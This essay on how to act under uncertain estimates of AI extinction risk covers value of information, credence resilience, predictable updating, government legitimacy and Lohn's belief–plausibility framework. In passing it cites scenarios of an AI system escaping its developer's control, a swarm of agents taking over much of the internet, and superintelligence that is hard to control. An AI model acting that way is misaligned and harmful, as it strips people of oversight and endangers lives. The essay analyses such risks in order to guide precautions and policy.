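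But Lewis's method requires her to know which experts to follow. He discusses someone in the early 1940s who wonders whether a vastly more powerful explosive is possible. Experts on explosives would generally have said no, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. On AI, the median odds of extinction given by AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of eight, and the listener can't choose between the two groups without some view of her own about the subject. Lewis accepts that nobody should be confident where a field is this divided. The listener may therefore have to act on a range such as "2% or 10%".

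### What an answer would be worth

Suppose a precaution uses up 5 units of something a person values and saves her 100 units if a catastrophe would otherwise come. If her credence in the catastrophe is 6%, the precaution saves 6 units on average, for a net gain of 1. It is worth taking whenever her credence is above 5%.

She could instead first check whether the researcher is a sound source. If he is, her credence becomes 10% and she buys the precaution, for an average gain of 10 − 5 = 5. If he isn't, it becomes 2% and she doesn't buy it.

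| What she does | If the source is sound (10%) | If the source is unsound (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys now | +5 | −3 | +1 |
| Never buys | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks, then decides | +5 | 0 | +2.5 |

Checking raises the average from 1 to 2.5, so she should be willing to give up as much as 1.5 to do it. This is the value of information, the amount by which she can expect a decision to improve if she answers a question before making it. All of it comes from the 50% chance that the source is unsound, in which case checking lets her avoid a loss of 3.

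Real checks are less reliable. She might ask the researcher what he believed before he joined the company, or read his best critic, and still judge him wrongly. Suppose her verdict is right 80% of the time. If she judges him sound, her credence should be 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%. If she judges him unsound, it should be 3.6%, and she won't buy the precaution. Her average gain is then 1.7, so the check is worth 0.7. If her verdict is right only 60% of the time, her credence should be 5.2% even when she judges him unsound. She would then buy the precaution whatever she found, so the check is worth nothing.

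She must also allow for the benefit she loses by waiting. Suppose the delay reduces the precaution's benefit by 30%. If the source is sound, the precaution will be worth only 7 on average by the time she buys it, for a gain of 2. The source has a 50% chance of being sound, so her average gain from waiting is 1, the same as from buying at once. If the delay would reduce the benefit by more than 30%, she should buy now. Most checks take much less time than it would take to lose that much. If a catastrophe were equally likely to come in any month of the next ten years, a month's delay would reduce the benefit by less than 1%.

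### When checking changes nothing

Suppose another precaution offers the same protection for 0.1 instead of 5. It is worth buying at any credence above 0.1%. Buying it gains 9.9 on average if the researcher is a sound source, and 1.9 if he isn't. She should buy it either way, and her average gain is 5.9 whether she checks first or not. Checking therefore has no value, although she is as unsure about the researcher as before. A check would matter only if it could bring her credence below 0.1%.

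Chappell (2026) argues in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* that even a low probability of disaster justifies precautions. On this view, a reasonable person should give at least a 1% chance to superintelligence arriving within five years, and nobody can be confident that humanity would long survive it. Chappell concludes that AI risk warrants both urgent research and precautions, so people shouldn't wait for the research to finish before taking precautions.

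The 1% in this argument is the chance that the technology arrives. If it then had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the risk of extinction would be 0.1%, which is only just enough to justify the less demanding precaution and far too low for the more demanding one. So the argument supports measures that require little sacrifice well, but a person considering a large sacrifice needs a higher estimate.

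Chappell also finds it hard to tell whether some philosophers who dismiss AI risk think it is negligible, or accept that it isn't and think we should ignore it anyway. Asking them how high the risk must be to justify a precaution would help distinguish these views. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and turns down the cheap precaution must think it costs more or protects less than the listener thinks, or must reject this way of making decisions. Evidence about the researcher wouldn't settle that disagreement.

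Checking can also be pointless because the credence needed to change a decision is higher than checking could justify. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) raised the question of whether to keep paying into a pension. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told the newspaper in reply that predictions are guesses, not facts. She has written that AI forecasts vary so much because "we are clueless".

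A saver doesn't have to decide whether she is right. Suppose he will retire in 30 years. A 10% chance that nobody will be alive by then lowers the average value of his pension by 10%, the same effect as lowering his annual return by about 0.35 percentage points. At 2%, the effect is about 0.07 points. Few people would give up a pension for either, so he can keep paying in without knowing which figure is better. At 50%, the effect would be about 2.3 points a year, and he might reasonably save less. According to IBTimes UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years*, Nate Soares, who thinks the chance of extinction within a decade is above 50%, hasn't contributed to his retirement account for about ten years.

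If checking the source can only leave the listener at 2% or 10%, it matters only for decisions whose threshold lies between those figures. A reader commenting on Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, thought that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction would call for very similar policies. That would be true of any policy worth adopting above 1%, but not of the listener's first precaution, which is worth taking only above 5%. If none of a person's decisions has a threshold between the two figures, arguing over them is closer to what Harford calls "cognitive snack food", his term for predictions people make as small talk.

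### Resilience

A credence is resilient if more evidence would barely move it. One person might say 6% after years of study and expect to say 6% next year, while another says 6% because she can't tell whether the answer is 2% or 10%. The precaution that costs 5 has the same expected value for both of them today, but the second person has more reason to wait because new evidence is more likely to change her credence.

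| Credence after checking (even odds of each) | Average gain from buying now | Average gain from checking first | Value of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% whatever she finds | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5.5% or 6.5% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2% or 10% | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 0% or 12% | 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

In the second row, her credence will move, but not past 5%, so she learns something that makes no difference to her choice.

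A reversible step can be better than either acting or waiting. Suppose the precaution is on sale only until tomorrow, which leaves no time to check the source. The seller will reserve it for a non-refundable deposit of 1, which counts towards the price. If the source proves sound, the listener pays the other 4 and gains 5 overall. If not, she walks away and loses 1. Her average gain is 2, twice what she would get by buying outright. The person with the resilient 6% gains nothing from the deposit, because he is certain to complete the purchase.

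Someone thinking of leaving her career to work on AI safety could first take an evening course or three months' leave. This would take some time and money, but she could keep or return to her old job if the reasons for the 10% turned out to be poor. Resigning is harder to undo, so it makes more sense for someone whose credence is both high and resilient.

GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* compares two cases in which someone gives the same probability but has a much weaker basis for it in one of them. It argues that people should be more hesitant to act when they are less sure of the reasoning behind an action. The table supports this when they can learn more by waiting. If the decision can't wait and no reversible step is available, two credences of 6% justify the same choice, even if one has a much weaker basis. Refusing to act is also a choice, and the reasoning behind it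 may be just as weak.

### Karnofsky's discount

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that weak evidence should lower the expected value itself. He criticised donors who put guesses into a formula and gave wherever the answer was highest. He thought donors should adjust any such estimate towards a prior, and adjust rougher estimates more. He later clarified that he objected only to taking rough estimates of expected value at face value, not to maximising expected value.

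Suppose the listener hasn't yet formed a credence, and a quick calculation suggests that a precaution is worth 6. From experience, she thinks precautions at this price are worth 3 on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of 2. If both the precautions' true values and the errors in such calculations follow a bell curve, the adjusted value is

(prior average × E² + estimate × S²) / (E² + S²)

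where S is the spread of 2 and E is the typical error in the calculation.

| Typical error | Adjusted value | Worth buying for 5? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | yes |
| 2 | 4.5 | no |
| 4 | 3.6 | no |

The calculation gave 6 every time, but she should buy only if it was fairly precise. Karnofsky thought that in practice people can rarely make this adjustment with an explicit formula and usually have to rely on judgment.

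Karnofsky's discount is consistent with the claim that resilience leaves today's expected value unchanged, because the two apply to different numbers. The discount is for a raw estimate that someone hasn't yet compared with everything else she knows. The listener's 6% already allows for the chance that the researcher is unsound. If she lowered it again because his evidence might be weak, she would be counting the same weakness twice.

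The discount is also a defence against the optimiser's curse. Suppose a donor compares ten precautions that are all really worth 5, using estimates with a typical error of 2. The one that looks best will seem to be worth about 8, because its estimate erred furthest upward. A person who reads many forecasts and acts on the most striking one makes a similar mistake. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer’s curse wrong way reductions* (2019) criticises the solution offered by Karnofsky and by Luke Muehlhauser, then his colleague at Open Philanthropy. The correction needs a prior, and in messy real problems people often have no good way to choose one.

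Forecasters of AI risk can start from different base rates. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* points out that the base rate of human extinction is zero, which suggests a very low prior, though it notes that the past is limited evidence. Nobody could be alive to record any other rate. In 2023, the forecasters who were concerned about AI started instead from the many species that died out when a more intelligent one arrived.

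In the example with a typical error of 2, someone whose prior average is 0 would adjust the estimate of 6 down to 3, and someone whose prior average is 8 would adjust it up to 7. Both would be following Karnofsky's method, but only one would buy the precaution. So thin evidence is a good reason to rely more on a prior, but it can't justify inaction unless the low prior is itself justified.

### Believing now what one expects to believe later

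A listener who starts at 2% thinks there is a 50% chance that checking the source will take her to 10%, and a 50% chance that it will leave her at 2%. If she trusts her future judgment, her credence today should be the average of the two, which is 6%. She should stay at 2% while she checks only if she is almost certain that she will find the source unsound.

In a 2023 essay on predictable updating, Carlsmith argues that many people make this mistake about AI. In his example, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a future model, will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the risk of doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her credence now should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But when GPT-6 is years away, she may not be able to imagine how frightened she will be. She guesses that a scary GPT-6 would raise her credence only to 20%, so she now puts the risk at 18%.

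Carlsmith thinks he did this himself in his 2021 report. His 5% estimate implied that if sufficiently advanced AI agents were developed by 2070, he would be about 92% confident on seeing them that humanity would be fine. When he imagined facing such machines, he expected to be more worried than that.

The rule about averages also limits how much more worried a person can expect to become. Nobody should think there is more than a 50% chance that their credence will ever double, or more than a 10% chance that it will ever rise tenfold. Suppose someone's credence is 1%, but they see a 20% chance that it will reach 10%. Even if it falls to zero otherwise, the average is 2%, so their credence should already be at least 2%.

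This applies to people who say they will take the risk seriously once a particular thing happens. Carlsmith imagines someone whose credence stays below 0.1% because no leading scientific journal has published the case for AI doom. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that one will, and publication would raise her credence above 1%, then it should already be above 0.1%.

Someone with a very low credence should also think it very unlikely that they will ever find evidence that raises it far. Thorstad once put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with that credence should think there is at most a 0.01% chance that evidence will ever take them above 0.2%. Similarly, someone who is 99.99% certain of doom should think there is less than a 1% chance that they will ever drop to 99%.

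A person can still predict which way her credence will move. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river. The passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that any such waterfall is deadly, so her risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, she will see a sign a mile downstream. She therefore expects, with 80% confidence, to see no sign and raise her estimate to 10%. She shouldn't raise it to 10% now, because there is a 20% chance that she will see a sign and lower it to zero. Similarly, someone who thinks superintelligence will probably arrive but will probably be safe can expect to grow more worried as it approaches. But if the passenger sees no sign and raises her estimate to 50%, she has either learned something else or started with an estimate that was too low.

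Carlsmith cautions against adopting a future credence that one expects to be irrational. Someone who is afraid of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once he is on the plane, but that is no reason to raise his estimate at home. Carlsmith also cautions against sticking to a low number just because a large increase would look inconsistent. He went from 5% to above 10% soon after his report came out, and by his own rule he should have thought an increase that large less than 50% likely. He doubts that new evidence explains all of the change and thinks the old figure may have been wrong, in which case the best response is to "just say oops".

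### A mathematician makes up his mind

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes going through much of this process in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* He had long worried more about climate change than about AI, but he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought much less about AI. In the summer of 2026, Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and immediately announced that he would leave mathematical research to work on AI safety, partly because he feared that AI could kill everyone. He then founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and invited Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel.

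Gowers agreed to join a panel before he had made up his mind. He says he wasn't an expert and wasn't as concerned as Tsimerman, but he didn't know how worried he ought to be, and the stakes were so high that he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the question. At this point, he was responding mainly to the worries of people he respected. Joining was a suitable response to a credence that new evidence could easily change, because it required little of him and he could resign if the concern proved unfounded.

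He also decided to examine the arguments, which he had been avoiding because he feared that if he came to believe in, say, a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he would feel obliged to do something about it. He had once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* because someone told him that nobody could read it and stay a meat-eater. Calculations of the value of information leave out this kind of fear. Free information can't make a person worse off if he only wants to make the best decision, but he can still find reasons to avoid it if he dreads what it may require of him.

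When he did look, he concluded that his objections had been what he calls "layer-1" arguments, the ones that come to mind first and have well-known replies. In a recorded conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, for instance, he had mainly objected that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill us. In autumn 2026, another mathematician who had turned to AI safety gave him *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares. He read it within a day and found it better than he expected. By October, his independent impression had changed as well, because he could now give reasons for taking the risk seriously that didn't depend on Tsimerman's opinion.

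If an objection has a reply, the objection was made too hastily, but the reply may also be wrong. Gowers accepts this and describes further layers of replies to the replies. He says he is far too uncertain to urge a particular position, and hopes only that readers who dismiss the risk because of initial objections will realise that they need to answer the usual replies.

A reader who already gives weight to Yudkowsky, Soares and Tsimerman should not count Gowers as a fully independent fourth source, since they prompted his concern and supplied many of his arguments. But he was a sceptic with reasons to hope they were wrong, and he judged for himself that their arguments deserve an answer.

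He also reports a calculation that supports Tsimerman's choice of career. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. The result is the same whether they lower the risk from 2% to 1.9% or from 10% to 9.9%. Someone deciding whether to join them might therefore learn more by checking the 0.1-point reduction than the 10% risk.

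## Should governments act on numbers that cannot be explained?

A government that stops a company from training a new model because of someone's p(doom) has to justify the decision to people who think the number is nonsense, whereas a person who stops paying into her pension for the same reason only has to satisfy herself. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no estimate of the risk of extinction from AI is good enough to justify such a government decision. They republished the essay in October 2026, a few weeks after Hubinger wrote ">10%", and say in the new preface that the estimates are no more rigorous than they were in 2024.

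They object to governments relying on forecasts of extinction, which is a narrower claim than the title may suggest. They accept that companies and private people might find such forecasts useful, and they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. They have two separate arguments against governments relying on these forecasts. The argument from reliability is that nobody has a sound method for producing the numbers. The argument from legitimacy is that a state owes reasons to the people whose freedom it limits, so even a correct number isn't enough if the government can't explain it.

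### Three ways to justify a probability

A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can appeal to past cases, a theory or her own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for forecasts of extinction from AI.

Car insurers estimate risk from past accidents among similar drivers. The estimate depends on which drivers count as similar, but it might vary by only 20% or so. For extinction from AI, people have proposed comparisons with extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

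Even thousands of past cases may not help if they are all much smaller than the event in question. The blogger titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. The death tolls follow a regular curve, and extending it to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the curve fits death tolls spanning a factor of about a thousand, and it would have to hold over a further factor of ten million. If it bent down very slightly, the probability could be a thousand times lower.

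A good theory can fill such a gap. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and they can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often a huge one should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to destroy agriculture. This works because the system is purely physical. The nearest equivalents for AI rest on the shaky assumption that a human-level system would need about as much computation as a human brain, and even if that were true, it would not show whether people could control the system. Carlsmith's six premises look more like a theory, but he assigns each one a probability by judgment and then multiplies them.

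That leaves the forecasters' judgment. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at no more than a hundredth of that. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the participants' written reasons and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer about superintelligent AI.

They also don't think a track record can show whose judgment to trust. Someone who has called many elections correctly wouldn't convince us that aliens will land within a year. They describe two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Telling them apart by their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another.

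Those figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and most of the questions are about fairly likely events. If both answered the same questions, all about events with less than a 1% chance, about a thousand questions would be enough under the first scoring rule. That is still more than existing contests offer, but a forecasting institute could ask that many.

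Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty for a forecast of 0% if the event then happens, which encourages uncertain forecasters to give higher estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor mention in a footnote that forecasters might also have reasons to give estimates that are too low, but they set these aside because the people using high estimates to argue for restrictions are the ones who have to defend their numbers. That reason concerns legitimacy, but errors in either direction matter when judging how reliable the estimates are.

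### Reasons for the people a state restricts

The argument from legitimacy rests on the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Narayanan and Kapoor apply it to open models, which anyone can download and run. A government that banned their release would be asking companies and users to make a sacrifice. If its only justification were a well-placed researcher's estimate that the risk is 10%, they would have no reasoning to examine. A public record of accuracy could substitute for reasoning, as it does for weather forecasts, but forecasters of extinction have no such record.

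In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor cite California's attempt to regulate AI safety as support for their view. The attempt united its opponents, who included scholars as well as companies protecting their interests. In Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many of the scholars thought the state was exceeding its authority, because its reasons convinced only people who already shared the bill's premises.

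The principle is hard to apply because reasonable people can also reject the belief that AI development is safe enough to continue. A parent who thinks an AI company is endangering her children could ask the government to justify letting it carry on. Governments usually need a stronger reason to forbid something than to allow it, but they require a licence to build a nuclear reactor without waiting for one to melt down. Whether training a superintelligence is more like building a reactor or publishing a book depends partly on how dangerous the training is, and the principle was supposed to help governments avoid that question.

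The two men later described what makes a government intervention "extraordinary", and so in need of an especially strong justification. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they name three features:

- It restricts people before there is clear evidence of harm.
- It burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm.
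- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order.

They are mainly discussing criminals who misuse AI, and a rule against releasing a model does burden a company for what criminals might do with the model. Hubinger is worried about a company's own system escaping control and killing people, which would be the company's responsibility. If a legislature passed the restriction in the ordinary way, it wouldn't bypass anything. Only the lack of clear evidence would still count against the restriction.

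### Policies that suit many estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives many examples, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, compulsory reporting of AI incidents, and more technical expertise in government. Their 2026 essay adds better screening of orders for synthetic biological material, and rewards for people who find security flaws in the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids.

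An example shows how far this approach can go. Suppose that a catastrophe would destroy 100 units of value. Compulsory incident reporting gains 1 unit by preventing ordinary accidents, and also cuts the risk of catastrophe by a twentieth. A pause in AI development costs 5 units and cuts the risk in half. (All the figures are invented.)

| Risk of catastrophe | Net gain from incident reporting | Net gain from a pause |
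|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1 | −5 |
| 2% | +1.1 | −4 |
| 10% | +1.5 | 0 |
| 30% | +2.5 | +10 |

Officials can agree on incident reporting even if they disagree about whether the risk is 0% or 30%. But after adopting it, they must decide whether to pause, which does depend on how high the risk is. If they refuse to consider a pause because nobody can justify an estimate of 30%, they are acting as though the risk were below 10%.

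Some policy choices have no safe compromise. Narayanan and Kapoor favour spreading AI widely, including through open models, because this keeps a few companies from holding too much power and gives defenders access to good tools. They acknowledge that it could also make a superintelligence harder to control, and they recommend pursuing such policies cautiously for now while being ready to change course. The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo helps to run, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It disputes several of the claims behind this advice, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people could control it without aligning it.

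Governments may also neglect policies that almost everyone supports. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor recall a 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank, which warned of a respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people. It estimated that most countries could prepare adequately for $1–2 per person per year. Governments largely ignored both the well-founded warning and the cheap remedy, and even since COVID-19 they have funded only a fraction of what is needed. Better explanations for AI forecasts might therefore make government action more legitimate but not much more likely.

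### If the estimates are unreliable

Rejecting an estimate of 10% doesn't show that the risk is low. A broken thermometer's reading of 40°C is no evidence of a heatwave, but the day may still be hot. An official who rejects every forecast is left with her own prior, and she needs a reason for that too.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. In a comment on their essay, a reader asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk, and added that policies ought to help whether the risk is high or negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor do give arguments, including that restrictions would leave the world dependent on a few vulnerable models, but these also rest on judgment about a future that nobody has observed.

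A product manager at Metaculus, the forecasting site, replied in 2024 that people who refuse to give a number still use words such as "negligible" and act on some idea of how likely the danger is. Anyone who says that restrictions would increase the risk has some idea of how much, and anyone who says that a policy suits a range of estimates has some range in mind. The manager thought that giving numbers at least makes these assumptions visible and helps people explain what would change their minds.

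The manager illustrated this with a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million but would raise that to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. But a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already implies a credence of one in 100,000, so the sceptic's stated figure is at least ten times too low. This mistake supports the manager's point better than the example does, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had said that the risk was negligible but that a big attack would be worrying.

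The reply also defends forecasts of unusual events. In December 2021, Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. Their forecast had risen to 70% by February 11, 2022, when some newspapers were still reporting that an invasion was unlikely. Russia invaded on February 24. That is a good reason to consult forecasters about wars, but Narayanan and Kapoor can accept it because they already agree that forecasting works in geopolitics. They deny only that the skill extends to AI extinction.

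Ignorance doesn't justify a high estimate either. titotal imagines a man named Ed who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't happen, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's answer is about 700 times too high. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 5% only to avoid seeming overconfident may be making the same mistake, and a government shouldn't treat that caution as evidence.

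Even an accurate forecast can mislead a government if the forecast already takes the government's future actions into account. Another reader of the essay compared AI with an asteroid. If astronomers were certain that we would deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, they would put the chance of a deadly impact near zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection programme for that reason. One of Hanania's readers suspected that some optimistic AI forecasts similarly assume that governments will step in. Suppose forecasters say the risk is 2% because they expect strict regulation, but would say 10% without it. A minister who decided not to regulate because of the 2% forecast would raise the risk to 10%.

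### "Big bang, low bar"

The philosopher Huw Price thinks governments should take some warnings seriously long before anyone can establish a probability. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering.

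His main comparison is with the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the elastic seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, had warned their managers in a memo that the seals might fail and kill the crew. Six months later, on the day before the January 1986 launch, forecasters predicted freezing weather. Roger Boisjoly and four other engineers argued for hours that launching was too dangerous, and Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, and one asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" The managers then overruled their engineers. A seal failed, the shuttle exploded and all seven people on board died.

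Boisjoly couldn't prove that the seals would fail, and he had no large trial to calculate the odds from. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman asked afterwards put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price argues that the managers didn't need to know which figure was right, because they had a specific warning from people who understood the equipment, and a mistake would kill the crew.

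Price uses the rate of serious accidents on commercial flights, about 1 in 10 million, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the whole species. Thorstad's estimate of 1 in 5 million, among the lowest in print, is twice that limit. By this standard, almost everyone who has given a number should want someone to investigate, and governments should look into the risk whether it is 0.1% or 10%.

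But if severity can make up for any lack of probability, it seems that someone could stop any project by describing a bad enough outcome. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and promises an enormous reward or threatens an enormous harm. Price answers that in practice people will have to rely on the expertise of those raising the alarm, and that the objection isn't relevant to AI because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny.

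His second answer won't persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, because it relies on the numbers they reject. A mugger could also claim a probability of 10%. The appeal to expertise is more promising, because it gives a government something to check other than the number. Boisjoly named a part, a cause and the conditions in which the part would fail, and he had worked on it himself. A stranger who announces that aliens will land next year offers no such details or experience to check.

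The principle is also easier to accept if it applies only to deciding what to investigate. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares an emergency room with a criminal court. Doctors examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because missing a heart attack is so dangerous. Courts let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. A government can likewise investigate a risk on weak evidence but require strong evidence before it restricts people. That would be consistent with both Price's principle and most of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about legitimacy.

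In 1942, some of the physicists working on the atomic bomb wondered whether an explosion could set off a nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the atmosphere would lose energy faster than the reactions could release it, and the Trinity test went ahead in 1945. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts this story to argue that the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. That is true, but the severity was a good reason to do the calculation.

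The two camps agree that at least one current warning deserves investigation. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet. The Homeland Security News Wire article says this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, but that such possibilities deserve serious investigation. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor call the claim somewhat exaggerated but worth studying, and complain that security researchers aren't interested.

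Investigation is less likely to give a clear answer about superintelligence. Bethe had a theory that could settle his question, and Thiokol's engineers needed only to wait for warmer weather. No calculation now available would show that a future AI system is safe, so a rule requiring investigation before launch could become a permanent ban. A government that adopts the rule should therefore decide in advance what finding would let companies proceed and how long it will wait. It should also remember that *Challenger* is famous because the engineers were right. Managers have surely overruled many warnings without disaster, but those cases get little attention.

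### Belief and plausibility

If a single percentage leaves out too much, experts could report more than one. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) recommends that experts separate what they know from what they don't.

He uses a die of which someone has seen only three faces. One has a star and two are blank. There are three reasonable figures for a star on the next roll:

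- One face in six definitely has a star. Lohn calls this figure, 17%, the Belief in a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it.
- Four faces in six could have one, since only two are known to be blank. This figure, 67%, is the Plausibility of a star, or what remains after subtracting the evidence against it.
- One in three of the visible faces has a star, so a person who had to name a probability might say 33%.

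The gap between Belief and Plausibility is ignorance, which in the die example comes from the three unseen faces. Lohn therefore describes an expert's view with three numbers that add up to 100%: the evidence for a catastrophe, the evidence against it, and ignorance. Two experts who both say 25% can hold very different views. One might have 25% evidence for, 75% against and no ignorance, while the other might have 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. The second expert gets 25% by leaving out the ignorance and dividing 0.1 by 0.4, just as the 33% for the die leaves out the unseen faces. Splitting the ignorance equally between catastrophe and safety would instead give 49.9%.

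The method becomes more useful, and more awkward, when a government consults several experts. In one of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. Suppose each means that all the remaining evidence points to safety. Multiplying their figures gives three amounts:

1. Both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 3%.
2. Both point to safety: 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%.
3. They contradict each other: the remaining 29%.

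Two popular rules deal with the contradiction differently. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 3% + 29% = 32%. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the rest, so Belief and Plausibility both become 3/71, or 4.2%. This is the same answer upco would give, and it is low for the same reason.

The experts might instead mean that they have some evidence of danger and none of safety, and are otherwise ignorant. If the first assigns 15% to danger and 85% to ignorance, and the second assigns 20% and 80%, their combined ignorance is 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%, and the government's belief in a catastrophe is 32%. Or the government might treat the experts' original figures as only 30% reliable and count the other 70% as ignorance.

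| What the rest of each expert's 100% means | Belief (Dempster / Yager) | Plausibility (Dempster / Yager) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of safety | 4.2% / 3% | 4.2% / 32% |
| Ignorance | 32% / 32% | 100% / 100% |
| Evidence of safety, with each expert 30% reliable | 7.8% / 7.6% | 58% / 59% |

An official who heard only "15%" and "20%" couldn't tell which row applied. Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

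These questions would help even if nobody did the arithmetic, because the expert's answers would supply part of the explanation that a bare estimate omits. The numbers deserve more caution. Lohn admits that the rules can disagree or give paradoxical results, and that experts may rate their evidence no more accurately than they estimate probabilities. Plausibility is also close to 100% for any claim that nobody has investigated, which Pascal's mugger could exploit.

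The extra figures also don't determine what a government should do. Suppose a precaution is worth adopting if the risk is above 5%. For the expert with 99.6% ignorance, Belief is far below 5% and Plausibility is far above it. But the gap between them does show that research could change the answer a great deal, which may be the most useful thing for an official to know when deciding whether to fund that research.

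### Should researchers publish the number?

In autumn 2026, several writers argued that researchers shouldn't give the public these numbers. Gold (2026), a software engineer, objected in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that people outside the technology industry hear "10%" from Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, and assume it is an expert estimate. During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists could study earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms, but Hubinger has nothing comparable. Gold also points out that Hubinger finished college only in 2019. He wants researchers to explain what could go wrong without attaching a probability.

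*Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Shendruk thinks such numbers get their authority from the speaker's reputation instead of from data, and distract people from harm that AI is already doing. Her examples are a fraud that used deepfakes of Canada's prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman, and a self-driving car that hit a child. Shendruk also misreports Hubinger's deadline as 2030 instead of ten years, as the L.A. Times did, and a number that even a careful critic misreports is a poor way to tell the public anything precise.

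Harford doubts that exchanging estimates leads to better decisions, and he wonders whether people trade p(doom) figures to start a serious conversation about AI or to avoid one. He describes planners at a mainframe computer maker who carefully forecast world demand for computing power. They hadn't considered whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles, so even a perfect forecast wouldn't have saved their business.

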